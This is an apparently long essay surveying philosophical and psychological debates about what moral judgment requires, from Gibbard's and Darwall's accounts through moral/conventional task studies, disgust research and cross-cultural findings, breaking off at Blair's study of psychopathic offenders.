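In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that an act is wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent him for it. "Rational" here means something like "makes sense". *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* applies the same idea to other kinds of evaluation: a credible claim is one that warrants belief, and an admirable act is one that warrants admiration.

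Gibbard holds that to think guilt makes sense is to accept norms that permit guilt. Accepting a norm is a state of mind, which he does not analyse as a belief about some fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a tendency to act or feel in ways that we are prepared to avow when we discuss what to do. Gibbard thinks it evolved because it helped our ancestors coordinate by talking.

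On this account, the onlooker could be furious with the girl who knocked the boy down by accident, yet not judge that the girl did wrong, because the onlooker accepts norms on which her own fury makes no sense. The onlooker could also be too tired to feel anything about the push and still judge it wrong, provided she accepts norms on which guilt and resentment make sense.

Gibbard also distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks to another person because an experimenter told them to. Gibbard thinks many of them accepted that they should stop, and would have said so in a calm discussion, but were in the grip of norms of cooperation and politeness. If so, we cannot tell which norms someone accepts from what she does under pressure.

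Gibbard's slogan in *Reply to Commentators* (2022) is that believing one must do something is requiring it of oneself. This may seem circular, since "requiring" might just mean believing that one must. Gibbard replies that we can identify the state of requiring by its part in leading to deliberate action. Similarly, we can say what it is to favour something by mentioning a tendency to promote it, without first using the word "good".

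Stephen Darwall agrees with Gibbard that wrongness is connected with blame. In *Moral Psychology as Accountability*, he and Brendan Dill argue for the connection with a case in which two people discuss whether someone must make an enormous sacrifice, perhaps risking death, to bring about the greatest good. Both think the sacrifice is the morally best thing to do, but one says it is obligatory and the other says it goes beyond duty. Neither is confused, so "obligatory" cannot mean "what there is most moral reason to do". Dill and Darwall conclude that the two people disagree about whether someone who refused without an excuse would deserve blame.

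The example shows that a moral requirement is more than a strong moral reason, but not that blame is what distinguishes them. Joyce could say that the two people disagree about whether morality makes an inescapable and authoritative demand in this case, and would work out whom to blame afterwards.

Darwall's own contribution is an account of what blame presupposes. If somebody is standing on your foot, you might tell him that it hurts. Darwall notes in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that the pain gives anyone who could end it a reason to do so. But you can also demand that he get off your foot, and in doing so you claim the authority to make the demand and to hold him to it. Blame contains a demand of this kind and also calls on the wrongdoer to hold himself to account. Contempt does neither, since a person can hold a liar in contempt without wanting any answer from him.

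Darwall's judge must therefore think that the pusher is answerable for what he did and that anyone, including herself and the pusher, has the standing to hold him accountable. Darwall adds that it is incoherent to blame someone while thinking he had sufficient reason to act as he did. So if the onlooker learns that the swing was about to collapse and the boy would not get off, she must stop blaming the child who pushed him.

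There is some evidence about what people want when they blame. Dill and Darwall cite economic games in which players paid to punish uncooperative partners they would never meet again. These players cannot have been trying to profit, but they might have paid out of rage, for the satisfaction of hurting the other player. This result alone therefore does not show that people who punish are demanding that a wrongdoer hold himself accountable.

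The demanding views also rely on feeling, so the dispute is not between reason and feeling. Gibbard is a sentimentalist, since he explains wrongness by guilt and resentment and treats accepting a norm as a motivational state, not a belief. Darwall also needs emotions through which people hold one another to account. Even Shaftesbury, at the start of the sentimentalist tradition, required more than kind feelings. He denied that the kindest dog could be virtuous, because it cannot reflect on its affections and come to like or dislike them. Gibbard differs from Blair because his judge needs norms about when her feelings make sense, whereas for Blair it is enough that the thought of the act has become unpleasant to her.

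### Having the concept, accepting the norm and assessing it

These six philosophers require three different abilities, which people often confuse. The first is having the concept of a binding norm, which means being able to think that someone must not do something, regardless of what they want. The second is accepting a particular norm. The third is being able to ask whether that norm deserves acceptance.

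A person can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others, so each needs its own defence. An atheist may understand that his neighbours regard the Sabbath as binding on everybody without accepting that it is. The onlooker may accept the rule against pushing even though it has never occurred to her to question it. Joyce's condition mainly concerns the concept. Gibbard and Hare also require acceptance, and Korsgaard requires the ability to reflect.

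Joyce defends the need for the concept by imagining creatures that evolution has made entirely friendly. They don't want to kill or steal from one another, and they dislike seeing anybody get hurt. As he puts it, they have inhibitions but no prohibitions. If one of them did kill another, the rest might be horrified or run away, but none of them would think the killer had done something he was not allowed to do.

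A person who has the concept of a prohibition can separate what she dislikes from what she thinks others must not do. A girl may hate her brother's whistling but admit that he is allowed to whistle. She may also not mind when he cheats a stranger, but still think that he mustn't. Without the concept, it is hard to see what she could be wrong about. If "he mustn't" only expressed her dislike, she could be wrong only about what she dislikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to the theory that whatever a person approves of is right for her. On that theory, she would correct a moral mistake by introspecting better, which is hard to believe.

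Prinz could try to explain these cases without the concept. On his view, the girl's irritation is not a moral attitude because she would not feel guilty if she whistled herself. But to say that the woman who feels guilty about dancing no longer believes in the prohibition, we need the idea of a prohibition separate from her feelings. Joyce seems to be right about this much, and his requirement is modest, since a child has the concept if she can think that some things are not allowed even when she wants to do them and nobody would stop her.

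The best reason to require acceptance comes from moral disagreement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann says eating people is wrong, and Beth, a committed cannibal, says it is not. If each were only reporting whether she disapproves of it, both could be right, and they would disagree no more than two people who say their names begin with different letters.

A moral judgment is more than a report of a group's norms. Suppose Ellen is a Presbyterian, and by "stealing is wrong" she means only that Presbyterians disapprove of stealing. A Buddhist sociologist could agree with her without condemning theft. Ellen condemns it because, unlike the sociologist, she identifies with the Presbyterian code.

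Ann and Beth need more than conflicting attitudes to disagree. If Ann wants cannibals punished and Beth does not, at least one of them will be disappointed. The same is true of two children who want the same swing, yet they need not disagree about anything. The children do disagree if each also thinks that the other must give way. Gibbard can explain the difference, because each child then accepts a norm that rules out what the other's norm demands.

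According to Sinclair, Nichols explains moral disagreements as disputes about what our normative theory contains and implies. But two historians can dispute what the laws of ancient Babylon contained without making a moral judgment, because neither lives by those laws. For a dispute to be moral, the people in it have to treat the theory as one that guides them. So Nichols also needs some form of acceptance, though this may only be the general capacity to be guided by rules, which he already assumes people have.

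Nye (2022), in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, gives two cases that support the same conclusion. In the first, a woman applies the phrase "morally wrong" to exactly the acts that we call wrong, but she does not think this bears on what anyone should feel obligated to avoid, and she feels no obligation herself. Nye thinks that she does not mean *wrong* by it. In the second, a woman applies the phrase to acts that we all consider permissible, and she thinks people should feel obligated not to do them. Her verdicts are bizarre, but we can understand her as thinking that the acts are wrong. Agreeing with us about which acts to call wrong is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for making moral judgments.

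The ability to assess a norm is harder to defend as a requirement. Korsgaard's supporters might say that someone who cannot step back from a norm cannot regard it as a possible mistake. This is true, but people can be mistaken without being able to find out. A small child who believes that whales are fish is wrong even if she could not follow the biology. Likewise, a child who believes that the winner of a fair toss must give up the swing because the loser is crying may be wrong about what the winner owes the loser, even if she cannot examine the norm behind her belief.

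A better argument is that acceptance without reflection looks too much like conditioning. The child who flinches when she raises her hand does not accept a norm, and perhaps neither does the child who repeats "no pushing" if nothing could make her reconsider. But a child can respond to reasons without reflecting on the norm itself. If she withdraws her protest when she learns that the push moved the boy out of the way of a falling branch, she is doing more than reacting to pushes. Jones would probably ask for more, since a judge who responds to reasons should also respond to reasons against the norm, but Jones need not insist on the deliberate examination of motives that Korsgaard requires.

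Reflection can change a norm over time. Nye describes someone who feels less strongly obliged not to hurt animals than not to hurt people. She asks herself why species should matter, considers the answer that animals are less intelligent, and realises that she would not accept this as a reason to care less about people with severe intellectual disabilities. She decides that her weaker feelings were unfitting, and changes both her feelings and what she buys for dinner. We might hold someone who could not correct her norms in this way less responsible for them. But the person in Nye's example was already making moral judgments about animals before she began to reflect, since otherwise she would have had none to correct.

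Hindriks and Sauer (2020), in *The mark of the moral*, take a position between Joyce and Korsgaard. They propose that a norm is moral if and only if it is justifiable to all, and they put most norms about disgust and group loyalty into a separate domain, which they call ethics. Applied to the person judging, this would require her to regard the norm as one that anybody could be given good reason to accept. They cite a finding that people give fewer reasons for their disgust at a violation than for their anger at one. This suggests that people treat the two kinds of norm differently, but not that only norms with a general justification are moral. A man who condemns someone for eating a dead pet, and can say only that it is disgusting, may still regard his judgment as moral.

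### Nichols's charge of over-intellectualization

Nichols thinks that accounts like Gibbard's are too complicated to describe what people actually do. In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, he says that contemporary sentimentalists escape the objections to earlier versions only by making moral judgment implausibly complex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of Gibbard's theory as "seriously overintellectualized", and reports an argument that we can set out like this:

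1. If judging an act wrong is judging that guilt would be appropriate, then nobody can judge acts wrong unless she can judge when guilt is appropriate.
2. Children do not understand guilt until they are about seven, so before then they cannot judge when it is appropriate.
3. Anyone who passes the moral/conventional task has a basic capacity for moral judgment.
4. Children pass the task by the age of four, and often earlier.
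5. So some children can judge acts wrong without being able to judge when guilt is appropriate, and Gibbard's account is false.

Justin D'Arms, another philosopher who explains moral concepts by the appropriateness of emotions, rejects the third premise. In *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement*, Nichols reports that D'Arms thinks children lack moral concepts even though they can use moral language to some extent. Children sometimes use words before they fully grasp them. A four-year-old who doesn't know that an uncle is a parent's brother may call a man "uncle" because he comes at Christmas and brings presents, and call a family friend "uncle" for the same reason.

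The task alone cannot show that a child has the concept of a binding norm, since she might give the same answer about a hot stove. Researchers also dispute whether the answers that count as moral in the task regularly go together. But D'Arms needs a reason to think that four-year-olds lack moral concepts, other than that his theory requires it. When a child tells the pusher that he is not allowed to do that, and insists that he give the swing back, she does not sound like someone warning him about a stove.

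The second premise depends on what it takes to understand guilt. In an experiment by Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian (1988), most four-year-olds said that a child who had stolen sweets would feel good about it, while most eight-year-olds said that he would feel bad. The younger children knew that stealing was wrong, but they may have been thinking only about the sweets. Gibbard's account also concerns what a thief should feel, whereas the children predicted what he would feel. A child could expect the thief to be delighted and still think that he should not be. To test the premise properly, an experimenter would have to ask young children whether it is all right for the thief to be pleased with himself, and whether others are right to be angry with him.

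Perhaps children do not need to put any of this into words. Many people speak grammatically without being able to state any rules of grammar, and Kant thought something similar about his moral law. He held that ordinary people have it before their eyes and use it when they judge, even though they do not formulate it in the abstract. Hindriks and Sauer likewise allow that people may rely on justifiability only implicitly. Psychologists can also describe a norm as part of someone's mind without supposing that she has thought about it. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) describes one such model, from Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which norms come with motivations to comply with them and to punish people who break them.

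This reply helps Gibbard only if children accept the right norms. The onlooker plainly follows a norm about pushing, but Gibbard's definition requires her to accept norms about both guilt and resentment. She may do so to some extent. If she stops being angry with the girl who knocked the boy over once she hears that it was an accident, and tells another child not to be cross with the girl either, she is treating anger as something that can be out of place. There is less evidence that a four-year-old has norms for guilt, especially if she does not yet distinguish guilt from sadness or fear of punishment.

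He could replace guilt with something children understand earlier. Nye already has a reason to change the definition, since we may think someone who lashed out in grief did wrong without thinking she should feel guilty. Nye proposes that an act is wrong if the person should feel obligated beforehand not to do it. A child who wants the swing and feels that she mustn't push has at least the beginnings of such a feeling, whatever she knows about guilt. But she would still need some idea of when the feeling is fitting, so Nichols could repeat his charge, though with less support from developmental psychology.

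The charge does not apply equally to all six philosophers. It threatens Darwall's view if that view requires children to understand blame as a claim to authority, and Korsgaard's if hers requires them to examine their own motives. It is less of a threat to Hare's, since parents often ask small children, "How would you like it if he pushed you?" Nichols's evidence does not count against Joyce, because the children in these studies say that pushing is still wrong even if the teacher allows it, which is close to treating the demand as inescapable. Joyce has used Turiel's results to argue that much of morality is innate.

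So Nichols has a good case that moral judgment doesn't require an understanding of guilt, but a weaker one that it doesn't require accepting a norm that the judge takes to bind people. He says himself that moral judgment involves rules, and a child can accept a rule years before she can defend it. To find out whether the onlooker accepts the rule in this case, we would have to watch what she does when no adult is near, when the victim is a child she dislikes, and when she wants the swing herself.

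## Do people treat harm as wrong whatever the authorities say?

Most of the evidence about ordinary children and adults comes from interviews. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, Turiel, Nucci, Judith Smetana and others gave the moral/conventional task to participants of all ages. The moral cases included hitting, stealing and destroying someone's property. The conventional cases included chewing gum in class, talking without raising a hand and calling the teacher by her first name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answers overwhelmingly matched Turiel's predictions. Participants typically gave the moral pattern of answers about hitting, usually citing harm, and the conventional pattern about chewing gum.

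Most children answered like this by their fourth birthday. Smetana (1981) interviewed 44 children aged two and a half to nearly five at two preschools, and found the difference even at that age. Sackris describes Turiel's interview with a five-year-old boy, who said that hitting would still be wrong at a school that permitted it, because it harms others. The interviewer also asked whether children could go naked on warm days if their school had no rule against it, and the boy thought that would be fine, "because it is the rule".

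So Kohlberg was wrong to think that young children see every rule as only a matter of what gets punished. It is less clear how they tell different kinds of rules apart. Turiel thinks the child at the swing does it by reasoning. In his account, she sees that the boy is in pain, connects this with pain she has felt, considers why the other child pushed him, and compares what happened with what would have happened without the push. She concludes that people ought not to push because it would have been better if nobody had pushed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this conclusion does not follow. It would also be nicer for the loser of a coin toss to have the swing, but that does not mean the winner ought to give it up.

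These findings fit any view that gives harm a central place in moral judgment, but they do not show how harm matters. The interviewers asked the children what they thought, not what they felt, so the answers do not show that feeling was involved. Hitting also breaks a rule that nearly every adult enforces, so we cannot tell whether children keep judging it wrong because of the pain or because of the rule. To separate the two, researchers need to ask about acts that break a serious rule without hurting anyone, or acts that hurt someone with everyone's approval.

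### Chicken, fish and a father's soul

Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller (1987) thought they had found many acts of the first kind in Bhubaneswar, a city in eastern India. They and their assistants carried out about 600 interviews with Hindus living around a medieval temple there and Americans from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. The participants heard 39 very short stories. In one, a man kicks a dog sleeping in the road. In another, an eldest son has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. In a third, a widow eats fish two or three times a week.

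Both groups thought kicking the dog was morally wrong. The Americans saw nothing wrong with what the son or the widow did, but the Hindus thought both had done something very wrong, and their answers to the follow-up questions fitted the moral pattern. They treated hardly anything as a mere convention. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that Turiel had mistaken a Western view of morality for a universal one.

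Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that these acts were harmless only under American assumptions. The Hindu participants believed that a son who ate chicken so soon after his father's death would prevent the father's soul from receiving salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that stimulates the sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it might have sex, offend her husband's spirit and suffer greatly for it. On this interpretation, the two groups agreed that people should not harm others but disagreed about which acts cause harm.

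Later fieldwork gives this reply some support. *When sentimental rules collide* (Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman, 2011) cites a study by Madden (1992), who asked Hindu priests to imagine that the deeds of the living do not affect the souls of the dead. Those who were willing to do so tended to say that the acts would then no longer be wrong. If they had valued the prohibition for its own sake, they should have kept it. But some priests may have been unwilling because their objection to the chicken did not depend on what happens to souls, and the finding does not cover those priests.

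The priests' answers favour sensitivity to harm, but of a different kind from the one Blair described. His account relies on an aversion to signs of distress, such as sobbing or a sad face, and a dead man's soul shows none. The priests needed a belief about who would suffer and why.

### Wrongs that hurt nobody

Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) asked participants directly whether an act had harmed anyone. They interviewed 360 adults and children, rich and poor, in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. Porto Alegre was fairly wealthy and westernized, while Recife was poorer and less westernized. The interviews used stories that were meant to be shocking without containing a victim. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a brother and sister secretly kiss passionately on the mouth. In a third, a man buys a dead chicken at the supermarket every week,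 has sex with it, and then cooks it for dinner.

Participants in Recife were the most likely to treat such acts as moral transgressions, and those in Philadelphia were the least likely. Social class made a much larger difference than city, with poorer people moralizing more in all three cities. Among those who moralized, how much a story bothered them predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it had harmed anyone. This gives sentimentalism some support and is evidence against the view that moral judgment is always about harm.

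However, Haidt and his colleagues did not test for authority independence. They never asked whether the man could have sex with his chicken if an authority allowed it. They asked whether someone should stop or punish him, and whether the custom would be wrong in a foreign country where people often did it. Turiel's collaborators do not count the punishment question as evidence of a moral judgment, because people also punish breaches of convention. For example, a girl may lose her break for chewing gum, though nobody thinks chewing gum is immoral.

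Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues (2016, 2020) filled this gap. Their cases included eating a pet dog that a car had run over, cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. They asked participants whether each act harmed anyone, then asked questions very close to Turiel's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many of the acts that participants themselves called harmless still produced the moral pattern. This is better evidence than Haidt's that people can treat an act as wrong whatever the authorities say without thinking that it harms anybody. It fits the view that people accept some norms as binding regardless of harm, but it also fits Nichols's view that a strong feeling about the act produces the judgment.

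Turiel had met a similar problem in interviews with American high-school and college students about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest, which he published with Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb in 1991. Students who objected to abortion often appealed to the harm done to the unborn child. Many of those who objected to incest said it would be wrong in any country and whatever the law allowed, but they explained this by what is normal, by religious or biological order, or by custom. Their answers met Turiel's own criteria for a moral judgment, yet he and his co-authors reserved the word "moral" for cases of harm, unfairness or violated rights. They can define the word that way, but then the claim that moral judgments concern these things follows from the definition and is not a finding.

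Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2014) offer a different explanation of why some people moralize more than others. Wearing pajamas to work may upset colleagues, but only because they have a norm against it. To see this, a person has to imagine a place where everybody has agreed to allow pajamas. The researchers gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and found that people with lower scores were more likely to say that wearing pajamas would still be wrong in such a place. This suggests that a person may give the moral answer because she hasn't really imagined the change, not because she thinks the norm binds everyone. The researchers suggested this might also explain Haidt's findings about the poor, but they did not compare rich and poor participants, so this is speculation.

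Cultures may differ in which acts they regard as moral violations or in which features they take such violations to have, and Landy's *Representations of moral violations* separates these two questions. A family in Recife and a student in Philadelphia might agree that a moral violation is wrong everywhere, and disagree only about whether eating one's dog is a moral violation. In that case Haidt's results are little evidence against Turiel's account of the form of moral judgments, although they still count against his account of their content.

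### The guest who spits in his glass

Nichols expected disgust to make a rule more than conventional even when nobody is harmed, whereas Turiel's theory predicts that it will not.

In Nichols's first experiment, participants read about a child hitting another, a child wearing pajamas to school, and disgusting breaches of etiquette. In one of these breaches, Bill spits in his water glass at a dinner party and then drinks from it. Nichols asked whether this would be all right if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. Participants treated Bill's behaviour much more like hitting than like wearing pajamas, though their reasons mentioned disgust and not harm. In a second experiment, participants also completed a questionnaire about how easily they are disgusted. Those who were easily disgusted rated the disgusting acts as more serious, and the others were more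 likely to say that the hosts' permission would make the acts acceptable.

If these results hold up, they favour sentimentalism over Turiel's theory, because a feeling seems to lead people to condemn an act that has no victim. But Nichols had not asked whether participants thought Bill's spitting had a victim, so Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron (2009) repeated the experiment with that question added. They found that 71% of participants thought Bill's behaviour had negatively affected the other guests. Those who thought so were more likely to say that it remained impermissible when the host allowed it.

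Royzman and his co-authors also suspected that the order of the tasks in Nichols's second experiment had influenced its result. Someone who has just condemned Bill may describe herself as easily disgusted because the glass is still on her mind. So they gave participants the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the story. This time, disgust scores did not predict whether participants thought spitting would still be wrong without a norm against it, or in a country where people found it acceptable. Their answers could instead be predicted from whether they thought the act harmed somebody.

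The two theories make different predictions about two imaginary diners. Anna is easily disgusted but thinks nobody at the table minds what Bill did, while Beth has a strong stomach but thinks he has spoiled everyone's evening. Nichols's theory predicts that Anna, rather than Beth, will keep condemning Bill after the host gives permission. The results suggest that Beth would do so instead, so they support perceived harm over felt disgust as the explanation.

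These results do not show that feeling is irrelevant. A questionnaire filled in two weeks earlier only roughly measures what someone feels when she reads about the glass, and failing to find a correlation is weaker evidence than finding one. Beth might also condemn Bill because she feels sorry for the other guests. Nichols could then give up his claim about disgust and say that concern for others supports the rule. But that would weaken his argument, because he used disgust to argue that feelings matter even when nobody gets hurt.

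Royzman and his colleagues reject both Nichols's explanation and Turiel's account of children's reasoning. They suggest that humans may have an innate prohibition against harming others that holds even when an authority commands the harm and gives certain learned rules their special status. This resembles Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics. It is closer to Joyce's view than to Blair's because it includes a prohibition and not just an aversion. But we cannot tell from the data on Bill's glass whether such a prohibition is innate.

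Other research on disgust supports the same conclusion. May (2019) objects in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* that Nichols measured people's feelings but never changed them, so his studies cannot show that feeling causes the difference. Other researchers did change feelings, for instance by exposing participants to a foul smell before asking them about incest. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* cites a meta-analysis of over 50 studies in which induced disgust made verdicts harsher by 0.11 standard deviations on average. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one only about 53% of the time. Even this effect vanished when the analysts allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

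Landy and Piazza consider it a robust finding that easily disgusted people condemn wrongdoing more severely. They argue that the effect is not specific to disgust or morality, because people who feel emotions strongly in general make more extreme evaluations of many kinds. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* adds that participants mainly associated disgust with possible infection. They found it disgusting for a nurse to change an elderly patient's soiled sheets, but thought it was good of her. In one study, ratings of disgust and immorality were significantly correlated for only 5.5% of individual participants, when about 5% would be expected by chance.

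Royzman and colleagues later ran a set of experiments in which disgust and sympathy favoured opposite judgments. They reasoned that if feelings determine how much weight people give a rule, then people should follow the rule backed by the stronger feeling when two rules conflict. In one story, Meg is hiking with her twin brother Dave when she has a fit that will almost certainly leave her paralysed. Her medicine is lost, and only sex with Dave would produce enough of the hormone that could stop it. He refuses because he considers incest deeply immoral. On Nichols's theory, participants prone to disgust but not to sympathy should side with Dave, and those with the opposite temperament should side with Meg.

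Across three studies, participants' views about how much harm each option would do predicted their verdicts far better than their feelings did. This supports the rationalist idea that people weigh harms. But Nichols never said how sentimental rules should settle dilemmas, and he distinguishes breaking a moral rule from acting wrongly all things considered. A participant might think that incest breaks a serious rule and still conclude that Dave should have broken it.

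### Do people see victims everywhere?

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein go further than Royzman and argue that people understand every wrong in terms of someone who does harm and someone who suffers it. The Psychologist (2015) illustrates the idea with Britain's decision in December 2014 to ban pornography showing consensual spanking and certain other acts. The film censors said they wanted to protect children. Critics answered that acts between consenting adults hurt nobody. The two sides disagreed about whether the films were immoral and whether they were harmful, and on Gray and Schein's view these disagreements were connected.

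Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward (2014) tested the idea in five studies of supposedly victimless wrongs. Participants tended to think that these acts had victims, especially when they had to answer quickly. Someone who condemned an act for another reason and then invented a victim to justify the judgment would presumably need more time, so the finding counts against the suspicion that people mention harm only as an excuse.

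But people may think of harm quickly because they already condemn the act. Similarly, someone who hates her neighbour may instantly suspect him when her bicycle disappears, and hate him just as much if he turns out to be innocent. To show that perceived harm leads to condemnation, researchers would have to change what people believe about harm and see whether their verdict changes, as it did for some of Madden's priests.

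Critics have also complained that the theory is vague. Jesse Graham and Ravi Iyer (2012) asked Gray and his co-authors for forty-four clarifications of an earlier version. If a damaged soul, an insulted flag and a weakened society all count as victims, it is hard to imagine a wrong without one, so the claim that all wrongs have victims has little content. But any stricter version has trouble explaining the participants in Berniūnas's studies who called an act harmless and still gave the moral answers. Gray and Schein could say that these participants sensed a harm they denied when asked, but the theory would then need independent evidence of what people sense.

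These studies suggest that perceived harm is the most common reason people judge an act wrong regardless of who permits it, though it may not be the only reason.

### Whipping, slavery and other adult wrongs

Nearly all the harmful acts studied in Turiel's tradition are things that children do to each other. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked adults online about more serious cases, to see whether they would also judge those harms wrong whatever the authorities said.

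In one pair of stories, a ship's officer finds a sailor drunk when he should be on watch, waits until he is sober and whips him five times. One story is set on a modern American ship and the other 300 years ago, when whipping was common, legal and generally accepted. Far more participants thought the whipping was acceptable in the older setting than in the modern one. In another case, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses elite soldiers to prepare them for capture. Participants were much more willing to accept this if his superiors and the Pentagon allowed it than if they had forbidden it. Other questions were about slavery and other grave harms.

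The results are hard to explain on a simple harm view. Five lashes presumably hurt as much in 1704 as in 2004, so a participant who responded only to the sailor's pain should give the same answer in both cases. A participant whose answers differ seems also to be applying norms that depend on the time or on what those in charge permit. This fits the view that moral judgment involves accepting norms, but it fits less well with Joyce's view that someone making a moral judgment must think of the demand as applying to people whatever their society or superiors say.

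Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2015) then interviewed adults in seven societies, five of them small, remote communities, about stories involving acts such as theft, wife beating and rape. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, participants judged harmful acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away. The researchers argued that humans evolved to care mostly about wrongs close to home, since condemning a distant stranger brings little benefit. But people can judge an act less bad and still think it wrong, as when a woman finds a robbery in Peru less terrible than one in her own street but has no doubt that both are wrong.

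Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza (2009) replied to Kelly and colleagues that harm is not enough for the moral pattern, because people must also see the harm as unjust or as a violation of someone's rights. The soldiers in the training case might be volunteers who agreed to rough treatment because it could save their lives. If so, a participant who accepts the sergeant's behaviour when his superiors allow it may think that it wrongs nobody. Piazza and Sousa (2016) replied similarly to Fessler's team that moral judgments are not parochial when injustice is at stake.

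As with the coin toss, people would then be distinguishing harms that wrong somebody from harms that do not.

This reply risks circularity, because "unjust" is close in meaning to "morally wrong". If participants keep their verdict exactly when they think a harm is unjust, this may show only that people who think an act morally wrong go on thinking so. To avoid this, Sousa and his colleagues need to explain what makes a harm seem unjust without using the idea of moral wrongness, perhaps by pointing to whether the victim consented to the harm or deserved it. The reply would also bring them closer to the demanding views, since a person who thinks that somebody's rights have been violated is relying on more than the sight of his pain.

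Participants may also have been judging the person rather than the act. Someone who says it was "OK" for an officer to whip a sailor 300 years ago may mean that we should not blame him, given what everyone around him believed, yet still think the whipping was wrong. To find out, the interviewers would have to ask separately whether the act was wrong and whether the officer was to blame.

### Is moral judgment a natural kind?

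Turiel still needs a reason to think that the features in his questions pick out moral judgments. He might find one in the way scientists define substances. People could recognize water long before chemists knew what it was made of. The chemists started with samples that were clearly water, looked for what these had in common and other liquids lacked, and found a structure that explained the rest of water's behaviour. Philosophers call something like water a natural kind.

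Psychologists might do the same with moral judgment. They would start with clear cases, such as the judgment that hitting is wrong, and look for properties that regularly occur together in them for some underlying psychological reason. Turiel seems to have found such properties in his early work, because the features he asked about occurred together for hitting and stealing and were missing for gum and pajamas. If the properties do belong together, researchers can use them to identify moral judgments without first settling the philosophers' disputes.

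Kumar (2015) defends this view, arguing that the research reveals a concept of morality that moral judgments share and other normative judgments lack. On his account, to judge an act morally wrong is to treat it as seriously wrong, and as wrong generally, objectively and independently of authority. He notes that several earlier writers had used the moral/conventional task as a test for moral judgment without working out the theory this implies.

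Kumar allows for exceptions, as he must to account for mixed cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions orthodox Jewish children who thought that certain religious rules held whatever an authority said, but did not apply to everyone. American college students gave a similarly mixed answer about a breach of etiquette. Hindriks and Sauer observe that judgments based on disgust may have one, two or three of the four features that the task measures, which is partly why they put these judgments in a separate domain. Kumar can treat mixed judgments as borderline cases, much as a zoologist can say that birds typically fly without denying that penguins are birds.

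To accommodate the exceptions, Kumar needs something like what zoologists have for penguins, since they can explain why penguins do not fly and have other grounds for classing them with birds. This could be a mechanism that normally keeps the features together, with an account of what disrupts it. The whipping cases suggest that perceived harm, an obvious candidate for the mechanism, does not always keep the features together, and Berniūnas's cases suggest that the features can occur together without it. Stich (2019) concludes that the adult cases are a major challenge to the natural-kind view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the issue as unresolved, partly because researchers have never tried the task on many acts that people around the world take very seriously, such as blasphemy, speaking ill of the dead or failing to circumcise one's sons.

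The moral cases in these studies may be more serious than the conventional ones. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported at a conference in 2002 that children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional transgressions when the conventional ones seemed just as serious to them. If anything, the children thought the conventional rules more obligatory. A single conference paper cannot outweigh decades of published studies, but a larger study that also controlled for seriousness would be a good test of Kumar's view.

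That finding would fit Sackris's view that how important a norm seems depends more on the context than on the norm's content. He also complains that the evidence is circular, because moral philosophers cited Turiel to confirm the same features of morality that he had borrowed from them. This complaint is partly unfair to Turiel, because the children could have answered differently, but it does apply to the further claim that a child who answers this way has made a moral judgment.

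If Stich and Sackris are right, Nichols's argument against Gibbard loses its support for the premise that anyone who passes the task has a basic capacity for moral judgment. The findings about how children answer would not change. May already thinks that philosophers rely far too heavily on the task as a test.

We could also keep using the word "moral", much as gardeners keep using "weed" although botanists do not recognize weeds as a kind of plant. Gardeners can say which plants they want to be rid of and why, and somebody who calls a judgment moral would similarly have to say what she wants the word for. If she wants to know whom to trust with a younger child, it may be enough that a person notices when others are hurt and reacts against it. She will probably care more about whether the person accepts that promises bind if she is deciding whom she can hold to one.

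## Can someone make moral judgments without empathy or feeling?

Most of the people in these interviews could presumably feel distress at someone else's pain, so their answers cannot show whether moral judgment requires that capacity. A better test would use people who understand the questions but feel much less than most of us do. Researchers have looked for such people in prisons and among patients with brain injuries, and philosophers have argued about what autism shows about the role of empathy.

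### Psychopathic offenders and the teacher question

People with psychopathy tend to be superficially charming, manipulative and impulsive, and to feel little guilt or empathy. Psychologists usually diagnose the condition with a checklist by Robert Hare, which scores a person's traits and history of offending. In North America, a score of 30 or more out of 40 traditionally counts as psychopathy. Most people with the condition have no obvious trouble reasoning and can say what the rules are.

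Blair thought that the violence inhibition mechanism he had proposed was faulty in psychopaths. In 1995 he gave a version of the moral/conventional task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all of normal intelligence and facing charges of murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopathic offenders made no significant distinction between moral and conventional transgressions, whether Blair asked about permissibility, seriousness or authority.

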